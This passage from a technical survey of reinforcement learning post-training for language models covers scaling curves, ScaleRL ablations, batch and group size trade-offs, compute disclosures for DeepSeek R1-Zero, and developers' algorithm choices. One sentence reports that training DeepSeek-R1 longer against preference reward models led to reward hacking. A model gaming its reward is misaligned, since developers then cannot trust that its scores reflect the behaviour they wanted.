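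*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute and found that both fitted the observed range well. When both were fitted to the first 200 updates and tested up to update 350, neither predicted consistently better across runs and benchmarks. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted Khatri and colleagues' curve to models learning to prove theorems. The estimated ceilings were stable, changing by only about 1% when some of the data was left out, but nobody can check their accuracy because the true ceiling can't be observed.

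### Whether small improvements survive

Khatri and colleagues tested most of their design choices twice. They first added each one to a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Later they removed each one from the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect on the ceiling when removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Within the margin of error |
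| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Within the margin of error |
| Leaving out uniform groups | Higher ceiling | Within the margin of error |
| Generating continuously during updates | Faster, with a similar ceiling | Within the margin of error |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, not the group's | Little difference | Within the margin of error |

The two columns differ on which choices change the ceiling, most likely because the baseline was unstable. It broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were reaching the length limit, so any change that stabilized it would have looked like it raised the ceiling. Once the recipe was stable, no single choice changed the ceiling much, though most still made learning faster. A ceiling estimated from 4,000 GPU-hours is also uncertain, because a run like ScaleRL has made only about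 70% of its gain by then.

A stability fix that barely affects one model can matter for another. Removing the 32-bit layer made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Llama 4 Scout. GSPO worked about as well as CISPO on the smaller model once its clipping limits were at least ten times wider than the published ones. But some GSPO runs diverged, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't stop the divergence.

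Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation (as in GRPO), dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results in the large runs, as they did in the controlled experiments.

Rankings of algorithms are less dependable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that some rankings reversed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and that none of 20 variants of DPO reliably beat the original. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO's and GRPO's gradients with a reference gradient averaged over many more responses, and found that the batch size affected which algorithm came closer. Errors in PPO's critic could explain this, since a larger batch averages away noise but not the bias those errors introduce.

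### Spending a larger budget

A developer with more processors or time can sample more prompts per update, sample more rollouts per prompt, or make more updates. In the Tencent study *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size on fixed hardware. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt until it scored about 77% on the AIME. Each time they doubled the batch size, they multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt2$.

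| Responses per update | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 2,048, learning rate not raised | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 |

With up to 8,192 responses per update, larger batches shortened training but did not reduce the total number of responses needed. This fits the theory of gradient noise, in which larger batches allow fewer, larger steps only while noise dominates the gradient estimate. Li and colleagues checked progress only at intervals of tens of thousands of responses, so they could have missed modest differences in that total. In a separate test with PPO, learning per response stayed steady for batches of up to 2,048 and worsened at 4,096.

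Generating many responses at once saves time because the processor can read the model's weights once to produce the next token of every response. In the PPO runs, collecting four times as many responses took only 1.7 times as long. The time needed for updates, however, grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

ScaleRL may have learned so slowly with the larger batch partly because Khatri and colleagues did not raise the learning rate to match. They list a single learning rate for their reinforcement learning runs, and Li and colleagues found that doubling the batch without raising the rate took 67% more responses (last row of the table). Li and colleagues' runs were too short to test whether a larger batch raises the ceiling.

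Group size is more disputed. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts. With 32 problems per update, small groups learned quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups kept improving. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size rose with the budget until it reached 512, and larger groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On much harder problems, the best size levelled off sooner, and groups of 512 ended with lower scores.

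Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem at a fixed batch size. Li and colleagues found the same for groups of 8 and 16. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because in their main experiment going from 8 to 512 rollouts per problem also raised the batch from 256 to 16,384. When Cheng and colleagues held the batch at 8,192, longer training still favoured larger groups on the easier problems, but the hard ones showed no steady trend.

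Gong and colleagues' formula, which does not depend on the budget, minimises the error of a single gradient estimate, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured the outcome of whole runs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that problems interfere with each other during training. Even in the easier set, some problems that the model could solve at first ended with success rates near zero, and progress was more uniform across problems with larger groups. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested 4 to 32 rollouts per prompt and also found that larger groups work better with larger budgets.

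### What developers disclose

DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the longest ScaleRL run have unusually complete published settings. By Khatri and colleagues' account, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours.

| | R1-Zero | ScaleRL, longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion used per token | 8 billion parameters |
| Algorithm | GRPO with a small KL penalty | CISPO loss, no KL penalty |
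| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Rollouts per update | 512 | Probably 2,048 |
| Updates | 10,400 | 7,400 |
| Total rollouts | 5.3 million | Probably 15.2 million |
| Longest response | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | About 14,000 tokens |
| GPU-hours | 100,000 (H800) | 100,000 (GB200, a newer processor) |

The ScaleRL total is uncertain because the paper describes the batch in two ways. One passage gives it as 2,048 prompts, but elsewhere the figure appears beside a batch of 768 that consists of 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If 2,048 counts rollouts, the total is

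$$7{,}400\times2{,}048=15{,}155{,}200$$

If the batch size counts prompts, the total is 16 times as large, or about 242 million. The smaller total is more plausible because it implies about 18 passes through the training problems, while the larger implies about 290. GPU-hours don't show which total is correct. Each update took about 9 times as many GPU-hours as with the batch of 768, which falls between the two possible increases in batch size, 2.7 times and 43 times.

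R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts took about 68 GPU-seconds each, including the updates. Its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pre-training. This was already a large increase over DeepSeek-V3, whose entire post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

*DeepSeek-R1* trained against preference reward models only briefly, because longer training led to reward hacking. In the last reinforcement learning stage of the full R1 model, it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates. If the batch size stayed at 512, those updates used about 205,000 rollouts, or 4% of R1-Zero's total.

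Generating responses takes most of the hardware. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup used 64 of its 80 processors for generation and the other 16 for updating the model. In Li and colleagues' run with 1,024 responses per update, each update took about 101 of the roughly 357 seconds in a cycle, and generation presumably took much of the rest. With 2,048 responses, the update took 209 of about 572 seconds, which raised its share of the cycle from about 28% to 37%.

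### Which algorithms developers kept

Most large runs use GRPO or a close variant, often with their own modifications. According to Khatri and colleagues, MiniMax trained its M1 model with CISPO and 32-bit precision in the final layer, and Mistral's Magistral combined a DAPO-like loss with continuous generation. Neither used a KL penalty. R1-Zero used one, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, so after the first 400 the penalty no longer kept the model close to its starting point.

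Some large training runs still use a critic. ByteDance trained its large Seed1.5-Thinking model with VAPO, which has a critic, and Tencent's PPO experiments used an internal model and a critic with the same number of active parameters. Developers therefore haven't settled on one kind of baseline, as one would expect if the choice matters less than keeping the run stable.

DeepSeek still uses GRPO for its V4 models, but only to train separate specialists in different domains. It then combines the specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, with the specialists as teachers.

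### What a single large run leaves open

Developers rarely train a frontier model twice to measure the effect of one change. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length late in training, accuracy and response length jumped. The new limit was probably the cause, given the timing, but DeepSeek did not do a parallel run with the old limit. Nobody knows how much the change contributed to the final AIME score of 77.9%, up from 15.6% at the start.

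Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. DAPO beat DeepSeek's AIME score with half as many updates from the same starting model, but the two runs also differed in training problems, code and settings. Newer models also usually have better pre-training data, and the starting model alone can change the result more than any algorithm in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

Technical reports describe the method behind a finished model, but seldom the methods that failed. Khatri and colleagues note that the reports for Magistral and for Kimi and MiniMax models contain few experiments showing why the chosen settings beat the alternatives. A company may keep an algorithm because it fits in memory or because its engineers already have working code.

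Their own study does the most to fill this gap, but it ran most variants only once, mainly on mathematics. It also measured success on problems from the same distribution as the training data. This measure can mislead, because runs with small batches kept improving on it after their scores on separate benchmarks had stalled.

Even a total compute figure leaves out choices that affect sample efficiency. Two runs with the same total can generate very different numbers of rollouts, because a larger model uses more compute per token. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, asks researchers to report how much compute went to generating rollouts, updating the policy and computing rewards.
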